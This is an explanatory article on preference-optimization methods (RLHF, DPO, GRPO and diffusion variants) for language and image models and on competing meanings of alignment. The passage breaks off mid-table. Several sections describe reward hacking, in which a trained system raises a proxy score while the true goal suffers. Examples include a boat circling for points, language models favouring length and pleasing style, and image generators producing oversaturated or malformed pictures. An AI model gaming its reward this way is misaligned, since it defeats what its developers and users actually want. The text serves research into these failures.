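# Preference optimization for image, speech, code and robot models, and what alignment means there

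## What is preference optimization, and what does alignment mean for a chat assistant?

Preference optimization is a family of methods for training a generative model on judgments of which of two outputs is better. A rater reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. The two answers, labeled with that choice, form a preference pair. Training on thousands of such pairs makes outputs like the chosen ones more likely. The method became known through chat assistants, whose developers used it to turn programs that only continue a text into programs that follow instructions and decline dangerous requests. Developers now also use it on image generators, speech synthesizers, code generators and robots, with labels that may come from people, software tests or other models.

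The same mathematics applies to all of these models because it treats each one as a *policy*, a probability distribution over outputs for a given input. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses x for the prompt and y for the output, whether y is a paragraph or a picture.

Comparisons are attractive partly because they are easy to collect. Most people can say which of two summaries is better, but far fewer can write an excellent one. Comparisons also show what to avoid, which good examples don't. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), a study from the AI company Anthropic, compared learning from rankings with plain imitation in models of up to 52 billion parameters. Learning from rankings worked clearly better on tasks where quality comes in degrees, such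 as writing summaries. The study found little difference on tasks where an output either passes or fails, such as writing a program that must satisfy tests.

The standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has three stages. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good examples and keep a frozen copy of the result, the *reference model*. They then collect preference pairs and fit a *reward model*, which gives any output a score meant to predict how much people would like it. Finally they adjust the policy by trial and error so that its outputs score higher.

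### From comparisons to scores

Turning choices into scores takes an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives every output a hidden score r and sets the chance that A beats B to

P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, A wins 73% of the time. A lead of four points gives 98%, and a tie gives 50%. To fit the reward model, developers adjust its scores until the choices that raters made come out as probable as possible, which means minimizing −log σ(r(w) − r(l)) over all pairs, with w the winner and l the loser.

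The formula uses only the difference between scores. Scores of 102 and 101 also give 73%, so a reward of 2 has no meaning by itself. Similarly, a comparison between two terrible outputs records which is less terrible, but not that both are bad. The model also gives each output only one score. If half the raters strongly prefer A and the other half strongly prefer B, the fitted scores are equal, as they would be if no rater had a preference.

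### Reward against distance

With a reward model in hand, the obvious move would be to train the policy to score as high as it can. Developers hold it back with a *KL penalty*, a cost for moving the policy's output distribution away from the reference model's. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL for short, is the average of log[π(y)/ref(y)] over the outputs the policy produces, where π(y) and ref(y) are the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give to output y. It is zero when the two distributions agree. The objective is then to maximize

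average reward − β × KL(π, ref),

with β setting the price of moving away. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on outputs like those it learned from, and without a brake the policy can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

This problem has an exact solution:

π(y) = ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

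The formula multiplies each output's old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. It then divides by Z, the sum of these products over all possible outputs, so that the new probabilities add up to one.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible outputs, equally likely under the reference model, with rewards 1 and 0. At β = 0.5, the better output's probability is multiplied by exp(2), about 7.4, and the worse one's by 1, so after normalization the better output has 88% of the probability. The best policy still gives the worse output 12% of the time because this mixture scores 0.72 after the penalty, while always giving the better output would score 0.65 (a reward of 1 minus a penalty of 0.35). At β = 0.1, the factor is exp(10), about 22,000, and the better output has 99.995% of the probability.

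The formula multiplies the reference model's probabilities, so an output with zero probability under that model still has zero probability after optimization, whatever its reward. In this idealized form, preference optimization changes how often a model produces outputs it could already produce.

### Training on the pairs directly

RLHF is cumbersome, with several large models in memory and constant sampling from the policy. Rafailov and colleagues found a way around the reward model, which they called direct preference optimization (DPO). They start from the exponential solution and solve it for the reward. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

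r(y) = β log[π(y)/ref(y)] + β log Z.

So any policy that solves the problem implies a reward, which one can read off from how far it has raised or lowered each output's probability. The obstacle is Z, a sum over every possible output that nobody can compute for sentences or images. But the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, and two outputs for the same prompt share the same Z. It cancels:

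P(w beats l) = σ( β log[π(w)/ref(w)] − β log[π(l)/ref(l)] ).

The DPO loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over the preference pairs. Minimizing it is ordinary supervised learning, with no reward model and no sampling during training.

At the start, the policy equals the reference model, so both ratios are 1 and the formula gives the winner of every pair a 50% chance of being preferred. Each training step then raises the winner's probability relative to the loser's, giving the most weight to pairs that the implied reward currently ranks wrongly. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model could degenerate. With it, DPO matched or beat the older pipeline on controlling sentiment, summarizing and single-turn dialogue, in models of up to 6 billion parameters. But the loss constrains only the gap between winner and loser, so it can fall while both become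 less likely. DPO also usually learns from a fixed set of pairs gathered beforehand. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that this offline form tends to do worse than methods that keep collecting judgments on the policy's latest outputs.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) returns to reinforcement learning and scores each sample against others drawn for the same input. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), where the policy drew 64 answers to each mathematics question. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the *advantage*, determines how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of that answer. If one answer in four is right, with reward 1 for right and 0 for wrong, the right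 one gets about +1.7 and the others about −0.6. If all four are right or all four wrong, every advantage is zero, so the rewards give training no direction. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trained a second network to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group average instead, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists the memory this saves as a main benefit. Clipping limits the size of each update, and the loss directly includes a KL penalty, although some later work, such as *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), omits the penalty. The reward can come from a learned reward model, as in DeepSeek's original version, or from a mechanical check, which makes it a *verifiable reward*. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes the simplest kind, which is 1 when the answer matches the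 known solution and 0 otherwise.

### Reward hacking

All these methods raise a *proxy reward*, a measurable score that stands in for what people want. *Reward hacking* means raising that score without achieving the goal it stands for, or while damaging that goal. In a well-known case, a program trained on a boat-racing game circled endlessly to collect points instead of finishing the race.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy reward hackable if there are two policies such that the proxy ranks the first higher and the true reward ranks the second higher. In the paper's example, a robot cleans a house with three rooms, each equally worth cleaning. If its reward counts only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both other rooms, although cleaning two rooms is better. If the reward counts the attic and the bedroom,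 no such reversal is possible, because the one uncounted room can never outweigh a room that counts. Such cases are rare. The paper proves that, over the set of all policies, including those that act at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards is constant. This standard is demanding because a proxy can fail it over reversals that training may never reach. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a more practical definition, under which hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy does worse on the true reward than the policy it started from.

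Selection is part of the reason more optimization can make outputs worse. Suppose the proxy score equals the true reward plus random error, and the two have equal variance. When an output's proxy score is unusually high, on average half of the excess comes from better quality and half from lucky error. Stronger selection increases the excess, including the part due to error. True quality still rises in this example, but more slowly than the proxy score suggests.

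An actual decline requires the reward model's errors to get worse on outputs unlike those it was trained on, and the exponential formula shows how training the policy can make such outputs common. Suppose the reference model produces some strange output once in a million tries, and the reward model, which was trained on nothing like it, wrongly scores it one point above everything else. At β = 0.5, the output remains very rare. At β = 0.1, it makes up 2% of the policy's outputs, and at β = 0.05, more than 99%.

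Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect in language models. Collecting enough human labels would have cost too much, so a large reward model stood in for human raters. The researchers trained smaller proxy models on its choices, then optimized against the proxies. The large model's score rose at first, then flattened and fell, while the proxy's score kept rising. Larger proxies and more comparisons reduced the fall. The KL penalty acted like early stopping and did not improve the large model's score at a given distance from the starting model, though the researchers warned that this result could depend on their training settings.

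How far a model can safely be optimized depends on how many comparisons the raters have made. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved that in a simplified model the achievable gain grows roughly like the square root of the KL budget or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. When the number of comparisons is the limiting factor, a developer with a thousand of them would need a trillion to double the achievable gain, ignoring constants. The theory assumes that the quality of each response is independent, so that judging two reveals nothing about a third, whereas real reward models do generalize. Even so, the formula explained 97 to 99% of the variation in experiments with real networks and up to 300,000 comparisons.

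Xiao and colleagues report that policies trained with DPO exploit the same shortcuts as those trained with RLHF, such as longer answers and a pleasing style, even though DPO's reward is implicit.

### Helpful, honest and harmless

For chat assistants, Askell and colleagues gave an early definition of the goal behind the proxy, describing an aligned AI as "helpful, honest, and harmless". A helpful assistant makes a clear attempt at the task, asks for details it lacks and redirects ill-informed requests. For example, it might suggest another approach to someone who wants to build a website in assembly language, which is meant for low-level control of a processor. An honest assistant gives accurate information, is right 80% of the time when it claims 80% confidence, and does not overstate its abilities. A harmless assistant avoids offensive or discriminatory replies, politely refuses to help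 build a bomb and takes care with advice that could have serious consequences.

Nearly all of this assumes a conversation. An assistant can ask what the user meant by a vague request. If a request is risky, it can answer the safe part, explain the danger or say why it declines. It has many possible replies between full compliance and silence, all in the same medium as the task, and a rater can read two of them and judge which handled the request better.

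The three criteria also conflict, most clearly when a user wants help hurting someone else. Askell and colleagues acknowledged this, added that views of harm vary between people and cultures, and said that whoever deploys the system is responsible for defining alignment. In practice, annotators do much of the deciding. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) calls their latitude in judging which behavior is better "alignment discretion" and compares them to judges applying abstract principles that conflict. When annotators choose between a frank reply and a cautious one, they rank one principle above another, usually without anyone recording the ranking.

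In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic's researchers called their definition of alignment pragmatic and worried that training might leave models aligned only "on the surface". For instance, the gender biases of their trained models closely tracked those of the underlying language models. A method that reweights what the reference model already does could easily leave such biases in place.

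### Three meanings of "aligned"

Outside chat, researchers often use "alignment" more narrowly. In image generation, an output is aligned when it matches the prompt, so a request for a red cube on a blue sphere should not produce a blue cube. Winata and colleagues use the word this way for text-to-image models, but for speech they use it to mean training on listeners' judgments so that synthetic voices fit human preferences. This second meaning, agreement with raters' preferences, is the one a reward model can measure.

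In a third sense, a system is aligned when it acts in ways that everyone affected by its output could accept. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguished AI that follows instructions from AI that serves intentions, preferences, interests or values. Gabriel pointed out that following instructions literally can produce unwanted results, as when King Midas's food turned to gold, and that people's existing choices can be mistaken or unethical. Because people also disagree deeply about morality, Gabriel concluded that the task is to find fair principles they could endorse on reflection despite their differences.

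These meanings can easily conflict. If a user asks for a photograph of a named politician taking a bribe that never happened, an image faithful to the prompt would show the bribe, and raters judging realism for a developer would choose the most convincing version. The politician and the voters would have good reason to object, and the more faithful and convincing the image, the stronger that reason would be.

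### Preferences or the norms of a role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are the wrong target for alignment and that AI systems should instead meet the norms of their social role, just as we judge an accountant by the standards of accounting and not only by whether the client is pleased.

They argue that a rater who marks which of two replies follows the instructions better is usually judging how good each one is as a reply of that kind, against a standard such as helpfulness or truthfulness, rather than reporting a personal wish. On this reading, RLHF already trains models toward norms, and preferences are evidence of what those norms require.

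Preferences also pose problems themselves because they rest on reasons and values, change over a lifetime, and depend on context. Some are incomplete. A person may be unable to rank two careers, but a single numerical reward ranks them anyway. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept such rewards for narrow tasks like buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily trade price against quality, but reject them as the target for an assistant that acts across a person's whole life. They suggest that a good assistant accounts for its uncertainty about what someone wants, leaves hard choices to that person, and may dissuade someone who is acting out of anger or refuse to harm others.

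Adding up many people's preferences brings further problems. If most users say they would enjoy a model that generates copyrighted stories, their combined preferences favor building it. But a majority cannot simply override the copyright holders' claim, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider giving them a veto. If most annotators overlook a certain kind of discrimination, a model trained on the majority's judgments of harm will tend to overlook it too, so it may be better to ask the people who would be harmed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake to negotiate the norms, and expect different norms for different systems.

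The best-known case for preferences comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, whose reply to a critic appears in Gardels, in *Human-Compatible AI*. Russell regards "putting in values" as the mistake to avoid, because getting them exactly right is so hard and getting them wrong could be catastrophic. He argues that machines should instead learn to predict which life each person would prefer, with a separate model for each of billions of people, and should treat those predictions as uncertain. When people's preferences conflict, somebody must make a trade-off, whether a machine or the United Nations decides. This approach is attractive because people have the say over their own lives, rather than whoever gets to write the norms. A theory of norms would also still need raters to judge whether a particular reply respected the user's autonomy, so it would still depend on the annotators'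 discretion.

But Russell is defending something much richer than a preference pair. A rater who spends a few seconds choosing the sharper of two pictures reveals almost nothing about the life they would prefer, and nothing about the wishes of the person in the picture. The role-based view seems to describe more accurately what developers collect, and it directs attention to the question the raters answered and who chose it. However, it doesn't specify the norms. Developers of a chat assistant can at least draw on a long tradition of human advisers, clerks and librarians. It is less clear whether an image generator should follow the norms of an illustrator or a photographer, or be treated as a tool like a paintbrush.

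## How is an image generator trained on human preferences?

Most image generators gradually turn random noise into a picture, while a chat model writes its answer one piece at a time. Because of this difference, developers can't apply DPO directly to most image generators, and they have found three main workarounds.

A *diffusion model* learns from pictures that its developers have deliberately spoiled. They take a picture x, draw random noise ε of the same size, and mix the two:

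noisy picture = √a × x + √(1 − a) × ε.

At a = 0.64, the mixture contains 0.8 times the picture and 0.6 times the noise. At a = 0, only noise remains. A neural network receives the noisy picture, the noise level and the text prompt, and predicts the noise. Training reduces the *denoising error*, the squared difference between the predicted noise and the real noise. To generate a new picture, a program called the sampler starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes part of the noise the network predicts, for perhaps 50 steps. Stable Diffusion, a widely used family of open models, does all this on a compressed version of the picture to save computation.

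DPO requires the probability of an output under both the policy and the reference model. A language model assigns a probability to each word or word fragment it writes, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer. For a diffusion model, the probability of a finished picture is a sum over the infinitely many sequences of noisy pictures that could end in it, and nobody can compute that sum.

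### Preference pairs as denoising errors

Wallace and colleagues got around this obstacle with a method called Diffusion-DPO. *Alignment of Diffusion Models*, a survey by Liu, Shao and colleagues (2024), sets out the derivation, which begins by writing the DPO loss for the whole sequence of noisy pictures instead of the finished one. A standard inequality then gives an upper bound on that loss that involves only one step at a time, so training can pick steps at random. Working out which noisy pictures the model would have produced on the way to a given result is intractable, so Wallace and colleagues instead added noise to the finished picture, as in ordinary training.

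Each denoising step draws the next picture from a bell curve, and for bell curves the logarithm of a probability ratio reduces to a difference between squared errors. Let e(x) be the policy's denoising error on picture x at some random noise level, and e_ref(x) the reference model's error on the same noisy picture. The policy's improvement is

s(x) = e_ref(x) − e(x),

and the Diffusion-DPO loss, leaving out a weight for the noise level, is

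−log σ( β [s(w) − s(l)] ).

This loss replaces the log probability ratio in the DPO loss with the improvement in denoising. Training rewards the model for reducing its error, relative to the reference model, more on the preferred picture than on the rejected one. Suppose the reference model has an error of 0.10 on both pictures, and training brings the model's error to 0.08 on the preferred picture and 0.11 on the rejected one. The improvements are 0.02 and −0.01, so the gap is 0.03. With β = 50, the formula gives the preferred picture an 82% chance of being preferred, up from 50% at the start.

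The loss applies the same human preference at every noise level, although people judged only the finished pictures. Different stages of denoising shape different aspects of a picture, and a picture that lost because of a mangled hand may still have had a good composition. The survey by Liu, Shao and colleagues describes newer variants that give each step its own preference or weight.

A common source of pairs is *Pick-a-Pic*, a public dataset from Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023). They built a free web application where people typed a prompt, saw two pictures and picked one or declared a tie. The application then replaced the rejected picture with a new one, and this repeated until the user changed the prompt. The version in the paper has 583,747 training examples from 4,375 users. These users judged pictures they had requested for themselves, so they didn't have to guess what someone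 else had in mind, as paid raters do.

Diffusion-DPO's measured gains are uneven. *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (Wang, Ermon and colleagues, 2026) reports that on one set of test prompts, the method raised the average score of SDXL, a larger Stable Diffusion model, from 0.78 to 1.07 on ImageReward, a learned preference model. On GenEval, a benchmark in which an object detector checks pictures against their prompts, accuracy rose only from 55% to 57%. Accuracy on prompts asking for two objects rose from 71% to 81%, but accuracy on objects' relative positions stayed at 11%. Developers of major models still adopted the method quickly, and the Stable Diffusion 3 team applied it to its large base models.

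### When both errors rise

As with text, the loss depends only on the gap between winner and loser. Suppose again that both errors start at 0.10, but training raises the error on the preferred picture to 0.12 and the error on the rejected one to 0.20. The improvements are −0.02 and −0.10, so the gap is 0.08, and at β = 50 the winner's chance reaches 98%. The loss is lower than in the earlier example, even though the policy now models the preferred picture worse than before training.

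Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Diffusion-SDPO* that when they trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the standard method, both errors tended to rise while the gap widened, and picture quality could deteriorate. The same network weights denoise both pictures, so an update that spoils the rejected one can easily damage the preferred one.

Their remedy weakens the push away from the rejected picture when it would harm the preferred one. Let G_w and G_l be the gradients of the two errors, meaning the directions in which changing the network's weights raises each error fastest. A training step moves the weights along −G_w + λG_l, with λ = 1 in the standard method. For a small step, the error on the preferred picture changes in proportion to

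−|G_w|² + λ (G_w · G_l).

If the product G_w · G_l is zero or negative, the second term does not raise the preferred picture's error. If the product is positive, the two pictures' errors tend to rise together, and the preferred picture's error is kept from rising only if λ is at most |G_w|² / (G_w · G_l). For example, when |G_w|² is 1 and the product is 2, λ can be at most 1/2, so the losing picture's gradient must be cut at least in half.

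Calculating these quantities over all of a network's weights would take a lot of computation. Fu and colleagues therefore use gradients with respect to the network's output, which training computes anyway, and lower the limit by a safety margin. This makes the guarantee approximate. Adding the safeguard to several DPO variants consistently raised automatic scores for preference, beauty and match to the prompt on Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL and a newer model with a different architecture.

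### Denoising as a sequence of decisions

Reinforcement learning doesn't need a fixed set of pairs, but it needs a score for each finished picture and the probability of the choices that produced it. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) obtained the probabilities by treating every denoising step as a separate decision. The policy receives the prompt, the step number and the current noisy picture. Its action is the next, slightly cleaner picture, and the reward arrives only after the last step. The probability of the finished picture still can't practically be calculated, but each step draws from a bell curve whose center comes from the network, so its probability is easy to calculate exactly.

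Their method, denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO), generates a batch of pictures, scores them, and adjusts the network's weights for each picture in the direction

reward × sum over steps of ∇ log p(next noisy picture | current noisy picture, prompt),

where ∇ denotes the gradient with respect to the weights. Every step on the way to a high-scoring picture becomes more likely. DDPO worked better than an earlier approach that retrains a model on its own pictures and gives the high-scoring ones more weight.

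The reward can be any number a program can compute. In one experiment it was the size of the picture's compressed file. Captions almost never mention file size, so a prompt can't control it. In another experiment, a vision-language model described the picture, and a second program measured how well the description covered the prompt.

Many newer generators use *flow matching*, a relative of diffusion in which the network predicts a velocity that carries noise toward a picture. Their sampling is deterministic, so once the starting noise is fixed, the policy makes no further random choices whose probabilities training could raise or lower. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, put randomness back. Let t be the noise level, running from 1 for pure noise to 0 for a finished picture, and v the predicted velocity. Ordinary sampling changes the picture x by v dt over a short interval dt.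 The new sampler changes it by

[v + (σ²/2t)(x + (1 − t)v)] dt + σ dw,

where dw is fresh random noise and σ sets its strength. The extra term inside the square brackets compensates for the added noise, so that the pictures at each noise level keep the same overall distribution as before. Each step is again a draw from a bell curve, and GRPO can then compare a group of pictures for the same prompt in the way it compares answers to a mathematics question.

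Generating the pictures uses the most compute in training, so Liu and colleagues used 10 denoising steps per picture during training and the usual 40 afterwards. The rougher training pictures were still good enough to compare, and the final quality did not suffer.

They also used verifiable rewards. For counting, the reward was 1 minus the relative error, so an image with three cats instead of four earned 0.75. Training with such rewards raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's accuracy on GenEval from 63% to 95%. A separate run raised its accuracy at rendering requested words, as on a street sign, from 59% to 92%. These gains are much larger than what Diffusion-DPO achieved on GenEval with SDXL, but the model was trained directly for the test. The same automatic checker supplied the reward and graded the results, and the test prompts were new but built from the same templates as the training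 prompts.

Four separate quality scores on unrelated prompts stayed about level, which Liu and colleagues credit to the KL penalty. In the language models that Gao and colleagues studied, this penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. It did more for the image generator, where a run with the penalty took longer to train but eventually reached the same reward as one without it and kept its image quality. When the reward was a learned preference score, training without the penalty made the pictures for a prompt increasingly alike.

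### Passing the reward back through the sampler

Because a learned reward model is a neural network, the third route can use calculus to work out how a small change to any part of the picture would change the score. DDPO uses only the score, not this information.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, introduced reward feedback learning (ReFL), which uses a reward model's scores to adjust the generator's weights. They stopped a 40-step generation partway, had the network predict the finished picture directly, and scored that prediction. Before step 15, all predictions scored badly. After step 30, the scores generally separated good pictures from bad ones. ReFL therefore runs the sampler to a random step between 30 and 40, scores the predicted picture, and adjusts the weights so that this single step would have led to a higher score. It also includes some ordinary training on captioned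 pictures to keep the model from fitting the reward too quickly.

Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, scored the finished picture instead and passed the gradient back through the steps that produced it. Storing every intermediate calculation of a 50-step run would take a great deal of memory, so their method, DRaFT, recalculates some values when needed and trains small add-on matrices instead of the whole network. Passing the gradient through all 50 steps could also make it grow uncontrollably. Using only the last step gave the most reward per unit of computation, which is surprising because Xu and colleagues had found training on the last step alone to be very unstable. The two groups trained different parts of the network with different rewards, and neither result settles how far back the gradient should go.

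When the reward was a learned score for beauty, DRaFT reached high values more than 200 times faster than DDPO. That comparison used only 45 prompts, each the name of a common animal, and after an initial improvement the methods ended up producing nearly identical pictures. A faster optimizer also takes less time to reach pictures that the reward model overrates. Scaling down the add-on matrices after training is a partial safeguard, because it gives a model between the original and the tuned one.

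A developer's choice of method depends largely on what feedback is available. Diffusion-DPO needs only a set of labeled pairs and generates no pictures during training, but the model learns from pictures that other models may have made. Reinforcement learning works with any score, including an object count or a file size, but it requires generating many pictures and gives only a noisy estimate of how to improve the model. Backpropagation extracts the most information from each picture, but it uses more memory and needs a differentiable reward. If the real reward is not differentiable, a developer can train a network to imitate it. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025) describes this approach for generators that need only one or two steps.

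### Building the reward models

Someone still has to supply the score. Four reward models appear often in this research, and their developers asked different people different questions.

For ImageReward, Xu and colleagues took 8,878 prompts written by real users, each with four to nine pictures. Annotators from a professional labeling company rated every picture on its match to the prompt, its fidelity and its harmlessness, then ranked the set. This produced 136,892 pairs. The resulting model agreed with human choices on 65.1% of test pairs, about as often as two annotators agreed with each other (65.3%).

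Kirstain and colleagues trained PickScore on the Pick-a-Pic choices, starting from CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture fits a caption. The users who made those choices received no detailed criteria and picked what they liked. PickScore predicted their choices with 70.5% accuracy, compared with 68.0% for people shown the same pairs, and the paper calls this "superhuman". But those people were the researchers' friends and colleagues, who did not know what the original user had hoped to see. Random guessing scored 56.8%, because the scoring gives credit for ties.

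The third model, HPSv2, comes from *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023). They hired 57 people without special training in art, who made 798,090 choices between pictures from nine generators and some real photographs. Their written instructions explained how to weigh a picture's quality against its fit to the prompt, which the other projects left more open. Annotators were to choose a more beautiful, cleaner picture over a distorted or blurry one even if the worse picture fit the prompt better, and to decide by the prompt only when the pictures looked about equally good. For example, when the prompt asks for a cat with two horns, the guidelines rank a clean picture of a cat with elf ears above a blurry, malformed one. A generator trained on this score therefore learns priorities that Wu and colleagues wrote down in advance. HPSv2 predicted 83.3% of choices on its own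 test pairs, where two people agreed 78.1% of the time.

*HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) expanded the same project to 1.17 million comparisons, adding newer generators, high-quality photographs and choices made by users of Midjourney, a commercial generator. To qualify, annotators had to match the answers of 20 professional artists on at least 16 of 20 test pairs. Between 9 and 19 people then judged each pair on beauty, match to the prompt and overall coherence, and the model trained on pairs where agreement exceeded 95%. HPSv3 also gives each picture a range of plausible scores instead of a single number, which reduces the effect of labels that are probably wrong.

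Ma and colleagues tested all four models on each project's pairs. The table gives the percentage of human choices that each predicted correctly.

| Reward model | ImageReward pairs | Pick-a-Pic pairs | HPSv2 pairs | HPSv3 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 65.1 | 61.1 | 74.0 | 58.6 |
| PickScore | 61.6 | 70.5 | 79.8 | 65.6 |
| HPSv2 | 65.7 | 63.8 | 83.3 | 65.3 |
| HPSv3 | 66.8 | 72.8 | 85.4 | 76.9 |

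HPSv3 does best in every column, but the choice of test pairs matters at least as much as the choice of model, because some pairs are easier to judge. Wu and colleagues' annotators agreed 92% of the time when comparing images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with those from GLIDE, a much weaker generator, but only 65% of the time when comparing them with images from Stable Diffusion 1.4's successor. HPSv2's accuracy on the same two comparisons was 96.5% and 72%. During training, a reward model mostly ranks images that one generator made for the same prompt. These resemble the harder comparison, so the model's accuracy on them is probably lower than the headline figure.

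Keeping only the image pairs on which people agree removes careless labels, but it also removes honest differences in taste. A high score on the remaining pairs therefore shows that the model predicts a consensus well. That consensus depends on who was hired to label the images and what instructions they received.

### From pairs to scored lists

With a reward model, developers can also change the labels that DPO learns from. Pick-a-Pic often contains several pairs for the same prompt, and standard Diffusion-DPO treats each pair separately. A picture that narrowly lost to an excellent one gets the same label as a picture that lost badly. Wang and colleagues' Diffusion LAIR gathers all the pictures for a prompt into a list and scores each with PickScore. It converts the scores into shares that add up to one, then subtracts the average share from each to get the picture's weight. If three pictures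 have shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, their weights are about 0.27, −0.03 and −0.23. Training pulls the policy toward the first picture and away from the third, and the second has little effect.

The loss for a list of N pictures is

−Σ wᵢ sᵢ + (λ/N) Σ sᵢ²,

where wᵢ is a picture's weight and sᵢ is the same improvement in denoising that Diffusion-DPO uses. The second term penalizes large changes in either direction. The loss is lowest when sᵢ = N wᵢ / (2λ), so each picture has a finite target. In the pairwise loss, by contrast, a wider gap is always better, which is what allows the loser's error to grow without limit.

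On Stable Diffusion 1.5, LAIR raised GenEval accuracy from 42% to 51%, while Diffusion-DPO reached 43%. The gap was smaller on SDXL, where LAIR reached 59% and Diffusion-DPO 57%. Training SDXL with LAIR took about 140 GPU-hours, much less than Diffusion-DPO needs. Most of the benefit seems to come from identifying the best picture in each list. When Wang and colleagues kept only that information, Stable Diffusion 1.5 reached an average ImageReward score of 0.78, compared with 0.81 for the full method and 0.17 for the untrained model.

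The loss behind these gains uses PickScore's estimates of what the original users would like, instead of using their choices directly. Four of the five learned scores that Wang and colleagues used to judge the results, including PickScore, are CLIP or build on it, so they may well miss the same flaws. The GenEval result is better evidence because it comes from an object detector, which does not score beauty, but it covers only whether the right things are in the picture.

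## What happens when an image generator maximizes a learned score?

Training an image generator hard on a learned score usually gives its pictures visible flaws that the score does not capture. These flaws depend partly on the score. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the same generator on several rewards and tracked eight quality measures during training.

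The generator, Janus-Pro, builds a picture piece by piece, much as a chat model writes text. One run used HPS, the preference score that Wu and colleagues trained on hired annotators' choices. Another used Grounding DINO, an object detector, to look for the things named in the prompt. A third used a fine-tuned vision-language model to check whether the picture matched the prompt, and the last combined HPS with the detector.

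Training on a single reward mostly improved the measures that resembled it. Training on HPS raised HPS and a separate aesthetic score, but the measures of correct objects and prompt match fell. Training on the detector or the prompt-match judge raised those scores but lowered HPS, the aesthetic score and DeQA, a learned measure of image quality. The run that combined the rewards made steadier, more moderate gains. PickScore did not rise consistently in any run, even when training on HPS raised HPS, although the two scores had predicted human choices almost equally well on HPSv2's own test set.

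Under HPS, colors became vivid and then oversaturated, and objects lost their proper shape and position. The detector and the judge led to simple scenes with the object in the center, probably because a plain background makes an object easier to recognize. Adding the detector to HPS did not fix the oversaturation. All four runs also produced structurally broken pictures, with warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and, in one case, a human body merged with a bear's head.

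### Testing the scores on broken pictures

To find out why training allowed such damage, Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs of pictures. Both pictures in a pair came from the same prompt, but people had labeled one as free of artifacts and the other as containing them. A score got 1 point for each pair in which it was higher for the clean picture and half a point for each tie.

| Score | Clean picture higher | Tie | Broken picture higher | Accuracy |
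|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 0.51 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| Prompt-match judge | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| Object detector | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |

HPS's 0.53 could easily be due to chance, since random guessing would average 0.5 and there were only 202 pairs. The LAION aesthetic score, a small network that predicts how beautiful people find a picture, rated the broken picture higher in more than half of the pairs. The detector gave both pictures the same score in 143 pairs and was right on 46 of the other 59, so it seldom rewards damage but usually doesn't penalize it either.

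ArtifactReward is Hong and colleagues' own remedy. It asks an existing vision-language model whether a picture contains unrealistic artifacts and computes

score = p(no) / [p(yes) + p(no)],

where p(yes) and p(no) are the probabilities the model gives to each answer. The model's weights never change. Instead, an automatic procedure collects pictures that the current question misjudges, rewrites the question, and keeps the versions that separate clean from broken pictures best. This took only about 200 labeled pictures. The final question mentions irregular lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, and tells the model to ignore deliberate artistic style. The same team chose the pictures for tuning the question and the pairs for testing it, which probably gave ArtifactReward an advantage over the other scores.

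Hong and colleagues then added ArtifactReward to each training run and tested the resulting models on WISE, a benchmark where the language model GPT-4o grades the pictures. These are the results for HPS, on versions of Janus-Pro with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters.

| Training reward | Realism, 1B | Aesthetics, 1B | Realism, 7B | Aesthetics, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
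| HPS | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
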